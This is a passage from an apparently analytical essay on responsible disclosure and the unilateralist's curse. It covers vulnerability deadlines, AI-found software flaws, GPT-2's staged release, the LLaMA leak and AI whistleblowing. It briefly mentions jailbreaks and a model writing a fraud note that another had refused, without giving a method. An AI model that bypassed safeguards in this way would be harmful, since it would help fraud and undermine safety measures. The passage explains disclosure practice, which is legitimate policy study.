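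The kind of information released also matters. The Pentagon Papers gave the public evidence about a policy that it could debate and change, whereas a method for making a virus gives anyone with the skill to use it a new ability that public debate can't take away. The hydrogen-bomb article combined both kinds, since its defenders valued it for opening up a debate and the government feared it as a set of instructions.

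A person may also know something that the people holding back do not. Their restraint is then weaker evidence against acting, and she can often test her view by telling some of them what she knows. Austin had no such knowledge. He was following a fashion, and the danger came from something hardly anyone had considered.

Finally, peers may have a stake in the decision. Officials who helped run a failing war are poor judges of whether the public should read about it, and scientists competing for credit are poor judges of whether to publish. The would-be unilateralist may have a stake too, and if she feels sure of her case, she can easily persuade herself that all her critics are compromised. She can check this by asking people who understand the matter but have no stake in it, such as retired colleagues or experts in another country. If they also object, she can't attribute the disagreement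 to self-interest.

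## What can AI researchers learn from how software flaws are disclosed?

A security researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software faces a choice much like the one in the vaccine story. If she publishes it, users can protect themselves, but attackers also learn about it. Others may find the same flaw, and any one of them can reveal it. Many researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline.

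### From private report to public advisory

The person who finds a flaw first writes a report that lets the software's maker, or vendor, reproduce the problem, and sends it privately, for example to a security email address. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and prepares a correction, called a patch. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, often suggests a patch and helps the vendor test it.

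If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the center's staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and start planning publication. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. At the end, the vendor or CERT/CC publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can call it by the same name.

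A patch protects people only once they install it, and it may have to pass through several companies first. A chip maker may fix the software that runs its chip, but a phone's owner remains exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update. Willis (2025) of Project Zero calls this delay the "upstream patch gap".

### How long finders wait

CERT/CC (2000) announced in October that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Critics objected at once. The security specialist Alan Paller told Government Technology that keeping quiet for 45 days helped attackers, who didn't need that long, but he doubted that any policy could satisfy both sides. The limit is still 45 days, though CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets staff publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or when fixing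 it means changing an established technical standard.

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a patch reaches users within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that people have time to install the patch. A vendor can get 14 more days if it commits to delivering a patch within them.

The team kept these periods but in July 2025 began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, without technical details. Willis explains that this alerts companies that build on the flawed product and will have to pass on the patch. The team was still making these announcements in November 2026.

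AI companies now also search other people's software for flaws, and have set their own rules for disclosing them. The main policies are OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026.

| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
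| CERT/CC | 45 days, open to negotiation | Possibly sooner |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, with a possible 14 more | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days, with a possible 14 more | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| OpenAI | None | May publish without the vendor's consent |

### Why a deadline helps

If everyone who found a flaw published it immediately, the least patient finder would decide when attackers learned about it. Letting vendors choose the date would allow any of them to delay publication for as long as it liked, which is a form of spoiling. Google's researchers let vendors choose for over a decade before Project Zero existed. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. A deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw without letting it block publication indefinitely.

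Waiting is risky because attackers may find the flaw themselves. If the chance of this were 1% each week, it would be about 12% over 90 days and 23% over six months. Nobody knows the true rate, but Project Zero believes attackers and researchers find the same flaws often enough to make long delays dangerous.

A fixed deadline also leaves less to the finder's opinion of a particular flaw, and errors in such opinions drive the unilateralist's curse. Project Zero counts only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases. The exceptions include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, which it kept private for 216 days.

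OpenAI relies much more on judgment. It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, it thinks the vendor is unlikely to act. This flexibility could help a small team with a difficult repair. But it also lets a vendor keep asking for time, and OpenAI alone decides when it has waited long enough.

### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that publishing a flaw made a vendor who had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret would have about a 2.5% chance once it was public. Half of such flaws would then be patched within 28 days instead of 69.

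But flaws weren't published at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. A flaw might have become public because it was unusually serious, and vendors might have hurried to fix it anyway. The data are also old. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-plotted them, dates them to 2001–2003. The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

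Project Zero's own record is more direct evidence about deadlines. Between February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often.

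These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and there is no comparison group. Vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the fast repairs may have delayed others.

Google sometimes misses the deadline for fixing flaws in its own products. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those had been unfixed for 231 days.

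### When AI finds the flaws

Deadlines work only if people can repair flaws about as fast as others report them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has made one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations.

By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 possible findings in about a year, according to Anthropic. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent directly, without the firms' checks. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

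That share shows that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Anthropic says human review is the main limit on how many flaws it can report, and maintainers then have to write and test the patches. The share isn't comparable with Project Zero's success rate, because many of the reports were recent and some of the unchecked ones may have been mistaken.

The number of Anthropic's reports also weakens the case for strict deadlines. Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers little help, partly because vendors miss so few deadlines. By July 2025, it had published 95 unpatched flaws in its history. If maintainers missed the deadline for only a tenth of Anthropic's reports, a strict policy would mean publishing about 500.

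Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. After a patch appears, it generally waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details.

In mid-2026, the security company VulnCheck questioned whether Anthropic was keeping to its own disclosure timetable. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic has since published details of findings whose disclosure periods have ended. Anyone who sets such deadlines faces a dilemma. Vendors have less reason to hurry if they expect the finder to let deadlines pass, but enforcing every deadline could expose users to attack when a project's volunteers are too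 overwhelmed to fix the flaw in time.

Too much secrecy can also keep a warning from people who need it. Project Glasswing gives organisations access to Mythos Preview for security work, and Anthropic at first required these partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May 2026 that partners could now share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. This lets more defenders learn about a flaw, but it also means more organisations could reveal it too early, so how well this works depends heavily on whether they all apply the same standards.

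### Where AI research differs

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that lessons from disclosing software flaws may not apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of people. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret achieves less.

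In their account, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Which attackers benefit most depends on what the researchers release. A new idea is most useful to strong teams, working code to weaker ones, and trained weights to people who can't afford to train a model.

A simplified calculation shows how much the effect of publishing a finding depends on the available defence. Suppose that a share q of the attackers who could use the finding would obtain it even if it were not published, and that defenders who know about it could stop a share d of the attacks. Let 100% be the harm if all these attackers had the finding and nobody had a defence.

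| | Say nothing | Publish | Report privately to someone who can build the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm | q | 1 − d | q(1 − d) |
| Easy to defend against (q = 50%, d = 90%) | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Hard to defend against (q = 50%, d = 20%) | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Publication reduces misuse only if d is greater than 1 − q. If half the attackers would learn the method anyway, defenders must be able to stop more than half of the attacks for publication to help. The calculation leaves out attacks that happen before the defence is ready, which are a further reason not to publish immediately. A private report gives the best result in both examples, but only if someone can receive it, keep it secret and put a defence in place.

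For many harmful uses of AI, a researcher has no one to tell who could fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no company can patch. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and research groups, raises the same difficulty about realistic fake video. A researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and searching for the right people may reveal that the method exists.

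Detection can also be a weak defence. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others recognise such text. When the team used a detector to filter out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Even an accurate detector of artificial voices might be impractical if it had to monitor everyone's telephone calls.

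The developer of an open-weights model can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Old software also remains in circulation, but most of its users want the patch because it protects them. With open weights, the person who would have to install a safer version may be the one who wants to misuse the model.

Some findings reveal a new ability rather than a flaw. Suppose a researcher discovers a cheap way to train models to plan cyberattacks. Publishing the method would help anyone who wants to build such a model, while defenders might need to know only that such models are possible. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly point out that a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

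They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that carries such risks will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't count the wider benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which could still justify publishing. The balance also varies within AI, so a blanket rule of either secrecy or openness would be careless.

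### Flaws in hosted models

The comparison with software works best for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because one organisation is responsible for the model and can change it for every user at once by retraining it or adding a filter. A researcher who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety training, can report it privately and give the company time to respond. The fix may be less complete than a software patch, since a slightly different prompt may still work. If the same prompt works on several companies' models, someone has to coordinate the response, as CERT/CC does for software.

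Companies already have channels for some of these reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites outside researchers to report flaws in its systems. On HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive such reports, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company.

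That request sets no date by which Anthropic must reply. Taken alone, it would let Anthropic control the timing, which its own 90-day policy doesn't let other software makers do. An outside researcher is also in a weaker position than a large company's security team. Testing a system without permission can break its terms of use or even computer-crime laws, so she may be afraid to publish however long the company takes. A deadline would help her only if she also had legal protection when she waited until then to publish.

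A finding about a dangerous capability may need to go to a government. OpenAI's policy allows it to share software flaws with public bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, even without the vendor's consent. But that policy and Anthropic's 90-day policy cover flaws in software, not discoveries about what AI models can be trained to do. A public body could receive such discoveries in place of a vendor, but only if it had the expertise to judge the danger and the power to act on it.

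### Publishing research that is itself a hazard

Partnership on AI recommends treating openness in hazardous AI research as a matter of degree. Researchers can explain an idea without releasing the trained model, or give access only to people they trust. They can also release the work in stages, hold it back until protections are ready, or announce a publication date in advance.

A publication date announced in advance resembles a disclosure deadline, because it gives others time to prepare and makes it hard for the authors to delay forever. But the delay helps little unless someone uses it to build a defence. Partnership on AI also suggests that researchers might wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. This reduces the risk that cautious authors lose credit for a discovery, but it lets the most eager group set the date for everyone.

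Some organisations review research for possible harm before publishing it. A review can catch a danger that the authors missed, but reviewers may have their own reasons to favour one answer. Partnership on AI notes that researchers need publications for their careers and that companies can gain influence by giving technology away. Other pressures favour secrecy, since a reviewer may find it safer to say no, and a company may call a paper dangerous when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

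One careful organisation cannot solve the problem alone. If it delays a system to add safeguards, a competitor may launch a similar one without them. A conference may reject a paper for omitting dangerous data, or a funder may require researchers to publish everything. Partnership on AI therefore addresses its recommendations to research leaders, conferences and journals as well as individual researchers.

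Fear of losing credit helped to defeat the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, and software practice offers a partial solution. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same code. An AI researcher could publish a hash of a hazardous result and later prove that she had it first. The codes wouldn't show whether several groups had made the same discovery, though, because each group would describe it differently and get a different code.

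Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This advice closely resembles the principle of conformity. If five groups each publish because they expect another to do so, a dangerous method can become public even though all five would have preferred to keep it secret.

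The advice works less well when other groups will not follow it. If a rival has already submitted the same method to a journal and refuses to withdraw it, a researcher who stays silent may only delay publication by a few weeks. That delay still matters if defenders can use it. Otherwise, the researcher may do more good by publishing a defence alongside the rival's paper.

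## What happened when AI models were withheld and others released them?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, keeping the full model, the training code and the data to itself. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

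OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. Anyone who succeeded would be in a unilateralist situation, because they could make the model public even if everyone else withheld it.

Early opinion was divided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

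### The staged release of GPT-2

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release, making a model available in steps while watching for harm. It released larger and larger versions to the public while selected partners studied the full one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

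| Public release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

The partners used the time to measure dangers that people had only guessed at in February. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

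The search for a defence went less well. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s. If 1% of articles were machine-written and a detector misjudged 5% of articles of either kind, about 84% of the articles it flagged would be written by people.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover had explicitly adopted staged releases. OpenAI concluded that coordination was possible but difficult, partly because the groups had to talk candidly about unpublished work, often without knowing whom to approach in another organisation. Because some of these groups were following OpenAI's example, their restraint is weaker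 evidence that the model was dangerous than independent judgments would be.

### One student holds back

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish it on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. The project had taken him about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google had lent him the expensive hardware through a programme for researchers that did not ask for formal qualifications.

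Leahy thought GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, and he invited people to prove him wrong. Three OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour and taught him a good deal about the possible dangers, but he did not change his plan. He changed it after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. He reasoned that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, so that nobody faced ridicule or lost a career for delaying a release. On 13 June, Leahy announced that he would keep his model private.

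This comes close to moral deference, because he still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2. He deferred to a norm he wanted the field to have, not to a majority. Many of the people who wrote to him, and perhaps most of them, had supported publication.

Leahy's decision to withhold his model probably prevented no harm, because the model was poor. In *Addendum*, published the same day, he compared its perplexity with GPT-2's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. His model scored 43.8 on one standard test, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's, and 109.5 on another, compared with 8.6. He had made mistakes in his own evaluation, including letting training and test data mix, and he learned how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still withheld it,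 partly because others might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

His approach was useful because announcing his reasons and a date before acting gave others more than three weeks to find errors, and they found a large one within days. Despite his restraint in this case, he did not support secrecy in general. He later founded EleutherAI, a research group that builds large models, and in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* he argued for making AI more accessible to people who can do valuable research on it.

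### Two others publish

Before the end of August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied for master's degrees at Brown University, published a model of the same size, along with its weights. They and their colleagues gave two reasons in *OpenGPT-2*. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, but two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so a great many others could too. The second was that large language models were the best tool for recognising text written by such models, so publishing one would help defenders.

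They put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, and Google had again provided the hardware. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They had repeatedly tried to contact GPT-2's creators with questions about the model and its evaluation, without success. Leahy, who had publicly threatened to publish, heard from OpenAI almost immediately. The difference may be due to chance, but a company that hopes others will hold back has a strong reason to answer them before they are ready to publish.

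OpenAI released the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code or actual instances, and they acknowledged that they could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version's at 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

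OpenGPT-2 met the structural conditions of the unilateralist's curse. More than five groups could publish, one of them did, and nobody could undo the release. Gokaslan and Cohen justified it as being in the public interest, though a well-known replication also helps a young researcher's career. They had read OpenAI's reasons and rejected them on stated grounds, so their judgment wasn't an independent guess. Nobody has shown that the release did harm, so the case shows only that the most willing group decided for the rest.

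The release also changed little except the date, since OpenAI released its own full model less than three months later. But in August OpenAI had still been prepared to cancel that last stage if a partner found something alarming or people misused the half-size model. After OpenGPT-2, cancelling could no longer have kept a full-size model private.

Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) disagreed about what the delay had achieved. Cohen thought that withholding GPT-2 had slowed work on countermeasures more than replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended staged release as practice. He argued that a field that expects to handle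 much more dangerous systems needs examples to learn from, and that somebody has to create them.

### The LLaMA leak

OpenAI kept the larger versions of GPT-2 private for as long as it wanted, although others built copies. In some later staged releases by other companies, the model itself leaked. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

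Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. Meta argued that researchers needed full access to work out why such models produce bias, abuse and falsehoods, so it let them apply for the weights and approved applicants case by case. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) notes that government organisations could also have access.

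On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's confidential AI model. An engineer who compared the files with Meta's official version told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

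A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended the company's approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both. He said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

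Using LLaMA took some skill because it had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, and most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. But the version with 13 billion parameters ran on a single processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and Meta claimed that this version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests.

On 6 June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and had published almost nothing about possible abuse. As an example, they cited a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, which LLaMA wrote after ChatGPT had refused. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own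 servers instead. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science.

The senators could cite only two things that people had built on LLaMA. One was a tool that wrote profiles and conversations for the dating app Tinder. The other was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers took offline soon after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca may not have depended on the leak, since Meta had intended to give university researchers access to LLaMA. The rest of the senators' case was about what spammers and criminals might do in the future.

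### Why wide access defeats restraint

Meta's scheme would probably have failed even if almost every recipient had been trustworthy. If each of N recipients independently leaks the weights with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with recipients in place of actors. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, a leak is 99.3% likely.

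| Recipients | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.05% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

To keep the risk of a leak below 10% with 1,000 recipients, Meta would have needed each one's chance of leaking to be less than about 1 in 9,500, and it could not have established that from an application form. Reducing the number of recipients helps as much as making each one more careful. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers helps more than either, because users have no copy to leak and the company can close an account that someone abuses.

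The unilateralist's curse concerns people who have considered an action and think it good, but a leak can also come from a careless recipient or a thief. Whoever posted LLaMA was anonymous, so nobody can say whether they had judged the release to be good. Shawn Presser, a researcher who helped to spread the model afterwards, argued that it would be a milestone for independent research. The restraint of recipients who kept their copies private is little evidence about the danger, because some may have thought that publication would be harmful, but others may only have been keeping to Meta's terms.

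Meta fits the description of a unilateralist better than the person on 4chan does. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all kept the weights of their latest models private, and Meta was the most permissive of the group. Its motives were mixed. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, and Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, thought Meta was using openness to stand out from its competitors. To that extent, the release was also part of a commercial race.

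There was little sign of serious harm at the time. Days after the leak, The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had heard many warnings of a wave of malicious use but knew of no documented cases. The leak changed events more than OpenGPT-2 did, because Meta had announced no date for releasing the weights to everyone. Yet in July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use them commercially. The leak may have hastened that decision, or Meta may already have been moving towards it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI warned that companies will share less if recipients do not respect a good-faith attempt to share a model with researchers.

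### Restricted models in 2026

By 2026, companies were holding back far more capable models, for more specific reasons. On 7 April, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model was so good at cybersecurity work that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. It limited access to its partners in Project Glasswing, hoping to let defenders get ahead before less careful developers had anything equivalent.

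Caution may not have been the only motive. According to a draft announcement that Anthropic accidentally exposed in March, the model was very expensive to run, and the company was working to make it more efficient before any general release. The accident exposed documents but no weights, though it showed that a company with a strong interest in secrecy can make basic security mistakes.

CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), which summarises an article in TIME, reports that leading companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models over fears about cybersecurity and biological research. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.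 Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Like LLaMA's release, Astra's is staged by type of user, but OpenAI does not share the weights.

How long such restraint lasts depends on how many other groups could publish the weights of an equally capable model, and how likely each is to do so. If each had a 5% chance of publishing in any month, publication would become more likely than not after about 13.5 months with one such group, 2.7 months with five, and three weeks with twenty.

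Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. At that pace, the public would have had an open equivalent of Mythos Preview by early August 2026 and would have one of Astra by early January 2027. These dates are rough because the lag can vary by model and skill. An open model may match a closed one on general tests but be much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, or the reverse.

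Four months is also short compared with how long repairs take. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched as far as Anthropic knew, although maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous ones first. If the open models catch up on this schedule, many systems will still be vulnerable when they do.

### Does restraint buy time or concentrate power?

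The case for withholding weights is that a company can correct a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone has downloaded, a point the senators also made. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 to gain time to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let the public get used to such systems. On this reading, a replication a few months later doesn't prove that the restraint was pointless, because OpenAI's aim was to delay the release.

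Supporters of open weights answer that the time mostly benefits the company and its chosen partners. An engineer who had downloaded LLaMA told The Verge that open models prevent a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few others can offer complex AI. The senators accepted part of this argument, agreeing that concentrating expertise in a few firms could stifle competition and that a larger community can find and fix weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Open models can also serve people whom companies neglect. For example, the 2021 survey notes that researchers can adapt an existing model for languages with too few written texts to train one from scratch.

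Both sides can cite the delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's partners learned how convincing the model was before the full version became public, and Gokaslan and Cohen showed how little it took to end the delay. We can't infer much about Mythos Preview or Astra from either outcome. GPT-2 could write a plausible article but couldn't break into a computer, so a mistaken release in 2019 did far less harm than one might now.

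Part of the dispute is about who decides which people get access to a model, and a company could hand over that decision without publishing any weights. The 2021 survey proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers could then report unflattering results without fear of losing their access, and a company could not favour its customers or friends. For Glasswing, such a board might have admitted small software projects or foreign governments that Anthropic had no commercial reason to include. The board would not stop another developer from publishing an equivalent model.

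Better evidence could settle more of the disagreement, most directly a record of what defenders do with the delay. For each dangerous skill, researchers could measure how long an open model takes to match a restricted one, and how many flaws maintainers repair in that time. They would need to compare projects that got early warnings with similar projects that got none, because some repairs would have happened anyway. If both groups repaired their software equally fast, the delay would have helped little.

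Investigators could also record which models attackers use. A rise in attacks soon after an open model gains a skill that companies had restricted would support withholding. If attackers mostly use hosted models or open models that were already public, one more open release adds less danger. A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence either way. OpenAI couldn't tell in 2019 whether it had missed some, and companies can't monitor how people use a downloaded model.

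The charge of concentrating power should be tested differently, by whether companies widen access once the danger has passed. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 after nine months, although by then others had published larger models and OpenAI had little left to protect. If a company still reserved Mythos-level abilities for its partners after defenders had fixed the flaws, or after open models had caught up, that would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

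## When should an insider disclose confidential information about AI risks?

When a company keeps a model private, most of the evidence about its dangers stays private too, so the company's staff may be the only people able to warn anyone else. An insider who believes something is seriously wrong should usually report it first to someone who can check the claim and keep the details confidential. Telling the press about misconduct is easier to justify after such a report has failed, or when waiting for an answer would let the harm happen. Leaking model weights or dangerous methods is almost never a good way to warn people, because others could use what was leaked to cause harm.

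People often call all of these acts whistleblowing, but they differ in ways that matter for the unilateralist's curse:

| | Reporting to a regulator | Telling the press about misconduct | Leaking weights or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Largely, since officials can close a mistaken case | Only in part, since the company can reply but the accusation may stick | No |
| Who decides what happens next? | Officials | Editors, then the public | Anyone who obtains a copy |
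| Who could do the same? | Everyone who knows of the problem | Everyone who knows of the problem | Everyone with access to the files |

The number of people who could disclose matters least for reports to a regulator, because the same officials judge every report. It matters most for model weights, because one person with a copy can leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

A single disclosure can contain both evidence of a risk and information that could help someone cause harm. Ellsberg gave newspapers evidence about a policy, but an employee who sends a journalist the full record of a test on biological weapons may also be handing over a method. She can avoid this by revealing the scores and leaving out the procedure. An employee can also resign in protest without revealing anything confidential.

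### How a protected channel changes the decision

A protected channel lets an employee pass information to a named recipient without losing her job for it. The recipient judges her claim before the public learns of it, so she is no longer deciding alone, which reduces the unilateralist's curse. The channel also reduces the volunteer's dilemma, because she risks less by speaking up.

The effect could be large in the earlier example of five AI company employees, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a failed safety test is serious. Suppose an official judges independently of them, and reporting to the official has no downside for them.

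| What the employees do | False alarm reaches the public | Serious failure stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes to the press if she thinks the failure serious | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each allows for her colleagues' silence, and going to the press costs her a quarter of the stakes | 17% | 55% |
| Each reports to an official who is right 75% of the time | 19% | 25% |
| Each reports to an official who is right 90% of the time | 8% | 10% |
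| Each reports to an official who acts only if at least three report | 10% | 10% |

If employees report to an official instead of disclosing the information themselves, each can say what she believes without working out how far to discount her own judgment. Even an official with no expertise can do well by counting reports, since that amounts to a majority vote. But counting works only if the reports reach the same office and the employees formed their views independently.

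The unilateralist's curse can arise again if an employee can choose among many recipients, just as it can when an author submits a harmful paper to one journal after another. Agencies can reduce this risk by comparing what they know before any of them goes public.

### What changed after the Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were legal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by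 refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

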